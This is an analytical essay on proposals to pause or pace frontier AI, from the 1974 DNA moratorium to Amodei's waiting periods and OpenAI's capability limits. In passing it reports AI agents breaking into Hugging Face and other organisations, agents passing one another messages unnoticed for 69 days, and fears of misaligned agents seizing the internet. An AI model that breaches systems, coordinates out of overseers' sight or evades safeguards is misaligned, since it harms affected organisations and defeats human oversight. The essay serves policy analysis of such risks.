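If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, delay also sacrifices less than it seems to. A hospital that needs ten years to make good use of today's models loses little when the next model arrives a year late, and it can keep learning to use the existing ones during a pause. Slower progress at the frontier would also allow more time to build resilience. Companies, for example, have to find and repair flaws in old software before attackers with better AI can exploit them.

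## Pauses and speed limits proposed and tried

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Berg's group feared that bacteria might escape carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

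Nobody seems to have openly broken the moratorium. It ended after seven months, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. But they advised against the most dangerous ones and asked for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made such precautions a condition of its funding. In 1979, the agency's scientists reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and given the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The agency relaxed its rules, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. No known epidemic has come from a recombinant DNA experiment.

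The mouse experiments suggest that the danger was small, so the moratorium may have prevented little harm. It also caused little disruption, because few laboratories could do the experiments and nobody was selling products yet. But it did not affect secret work, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was starting a hidden programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

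In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror-image cells, asked that nobody build *mirror bacteria*. Many of life's molecules are either left-handed or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists thought building one would take at least another ten years. In 2025, researchers met in Paris in June to discuss what to forbid, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Researchers still disagree about how early to stop. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but a machine for producing them cheaply would also be a big step towards a mirror cell.

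A ban on mirror bacteria would take away little that anyone has now, and biologists can define fairly precisely what it would forbid. AI developers, however, would have to slow down a product that earns them billions, and they cannot identify which model would be dangerous.

### Calls to pause AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known call for a pause in March 2023. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The pause was meant to be "public and verifiable", but the letter named no inspector, and no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.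 A six-month pause might therefore have changed little at OpenAI even if the company had agreed to it.

The letter tried to limit the size of the next step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models could not yet deceive people or attack computers in any significant way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research on the models themselves, but people could have used the time to build the means of checking on developers, which takes years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned that a proposed set of federal rules relied on measures of recursive self-improvement and on certified assessors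 that did not yet exist.

In October 2025, the same non-profit asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. It set a condition for ending the ban instead of a date, so the ban would not expire before anyone had learned anything. But it did not name anyone to measure how close a company had come to superintelligence.

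Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, asked for a weaker measure, the option to slow down if necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interpreted this as a call for arms control among several countries. For this option to exist, governments and companies would have to work out beforehand how to check on one another. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported a few days later that Amodei also wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Those tests would help people detect dangers but would slow the research loop only if a model failed.

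The same month, the US government kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market. According to *AI #173*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the model had been offline for a week, and the Trump administration said it could return once Anthropic had fixed a way of getting around its safeguards. Mowshowitz thought such a fix was impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code can also recognize insecure code. The suspension stopped people from using the model but did not prevent Anthropic from developing the next one.

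In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and Amodei later used its title for his own goal. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains that pacing is more popular than a pause because a country that stops completely may have to start again from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as conditions change. But he says nobody knows how to put pacing into practice, so its supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.

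### What the companies stopped

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models breached other organisations, both companies paused some of their work. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
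| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident of its new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

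These pauses reduced the immediate danger by stopping the risky activity, and gave the companies time to repair faults they already knew about. But the companies decided for themselves when they had done enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" but do not say how long it lasted. They also complain that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

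Neither company stopped altogether. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before announcing its pause in general releases.

### Amodei's first essay

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. The first was that AI was advancing much faster than before, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for this. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before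 AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for an extra year or two as better day-to-day operations, alignment, better tests, and *interpretability*, research into what happens inside a model.

Amodei's plan had three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, for which they might need exemptions from competition law. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. He also suggested checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain level of capability could advance only with evidence that it was safe.

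The evaluators are meant to detect problems and to check whether the other promises are kept. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some banks must accept on their premises. Anthropic committed to this at once, and according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. However, thezvi writes in a later post that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect commercial secrets. Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they see, as happened with METR's report on Anthropic.

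### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the plan into five principles for American law, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, not only before releasing it. Public agencies or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A model would have to meet safety requirements before passing certain levels of capability. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successor.

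The waiting period is the only one of these principles aimed directly at the speed of the research loop. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which could be extended. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, during which a new frontier model may do safety work but not research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day period could become longer.

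How much a wait slows the loop depends on how fast the loop already runs. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, the loop would run at these speeds, compared with no wait:

| Time between models without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 days | 33% | 10% | 7% |

The wait matters little at today's pace but would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. Even if AI could develop each new model instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four models a year, and a 14-day wait about 26.

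Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. Delayed neutrons would be a closer comparison, because a waiting period lengthens the time between generations without reducing the improvement in each one.

The real effect would be weaker than the table shows, because older models can keep working on the next model during the wait. If the new model would have worked twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays the company by only seven days. The rule could also encourage larger steps, since a company that trained fewer, more powerful models would have to wait less often. Alternatively, the company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant enough to count. Evaluators inside the company could check its records to see which model had done which work, but they would still need a definition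 of a significant advance.

Anthropic's current two-week wait is also short compared with the time people have needed to find problems. OpenAI found the attack on Hugging Face 69 days after its agents began leaving one another messages, and METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A 90-day wait would leave enough time for an investigation of that length.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait on similar grounds. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 instead of stopping. He now thinks slowing to 85 would be a more accurate comparison. As an example, he assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add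 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add one to one and a half years. His figure of 85 is about right if models appear every four months. If they appeared every week, a 14-day wait would cut the speed to 30.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and better protection of the model's files against theft. The company says no incident caused the delay. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by about 27 percent in six weeks, so the delay is noticeable but small. Amodei considers it very substantial because the leading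 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for the next stage of their development, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay. The staffing changes would be harder to fake. Dozens of technical employees have moved from making models more capable to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are following.

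### A limit on how far AI may surpass people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. They want "evolving limits" on how much more intelligent AI may become than people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor the model.

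This proposal limits the level AI may reach and the size of each step, but not the speed between thresholds. It depends on measuring capability, for which Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model divides the text into N pieces and gives each correct piece a probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

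A model that gives every correct piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. But companies divide text differently, which changes the score. If one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 8, another model that gives the whole passage the same probability but splits it into 200 pieces has a perplexity of only about 2.8.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI calculates its figures from its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal names no inspector or penalty. Amodei would have the law decide, while Altman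 and Brockman rely on an agreement between laboratories.

Altman has less to gain from this idea than from most of his company's proposals. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". But nobody can tell whether the idea would ever slow OpenAI down until someone says where the first limit should be.

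The AI Futures Project has considered capping the risk each company may create. A cap could slow the feedback loop or prevent a dangerous step, depending on where the risk came from. Outside assessors would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which is harder than counting days. A worldwide halt would be easier to check in one respect, because inspectors could count and monitor advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

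### Too little, or too much power

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Amodei's plan assumes, without a convincing argument, that careful management can make AI safe enough. He supports compulsory risk reports and testing but doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country took part. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but that reason would not apply if those states paused too.

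Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has a plan with a similar gap. He wants people to keep control by using aligned AI to monitor and contain misaligned AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi notes that this would require a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

Other critics think the companies want too much regulation, or the wrong kind. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm could ignore them at first but would face their full cost just as it became a serious rival. The concern about officials is also reasonable, since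 they could use a power to block training to favour political allies.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei wants to hold back his competitors through auditors with personal and financial ties to Anthropic. The timing of the company's warnings has also raised suspicion. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's June report appeared days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who said AI companies were joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Part 2 came out eleven days after the share sale. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

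A commercial motive is a good reason not to rely on a company's word where nobody can check it, but it doesn't make a proposal wrong. It also doesn't explain some of Amodei's proposals well. He opposes any law that would protect AI companies from lawsuits merely because they had followed the rules, and he wants states to be free to regulate more strictly than Congress. A public agency with its own testers would address the objection about auditors better than evaluators from the small community in which many of Anthropic's staff have worked.

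### Governments and rivals

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, quickly supported Amodei's September essay. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse but would not change the loop inside the laboratory. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and in September one of its employees said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

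President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In late September, CBS News quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. These could help people detect problems, but the accord sets no speed limit and would not by itself slow the work.

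The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips. China would have to accept a slower pace from a weaker position. The two governments have nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel may help each country learn sooner of an accident in the other, but it does not limit either side's research.

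Some members of Congress want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their allies, the Democrats, take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.
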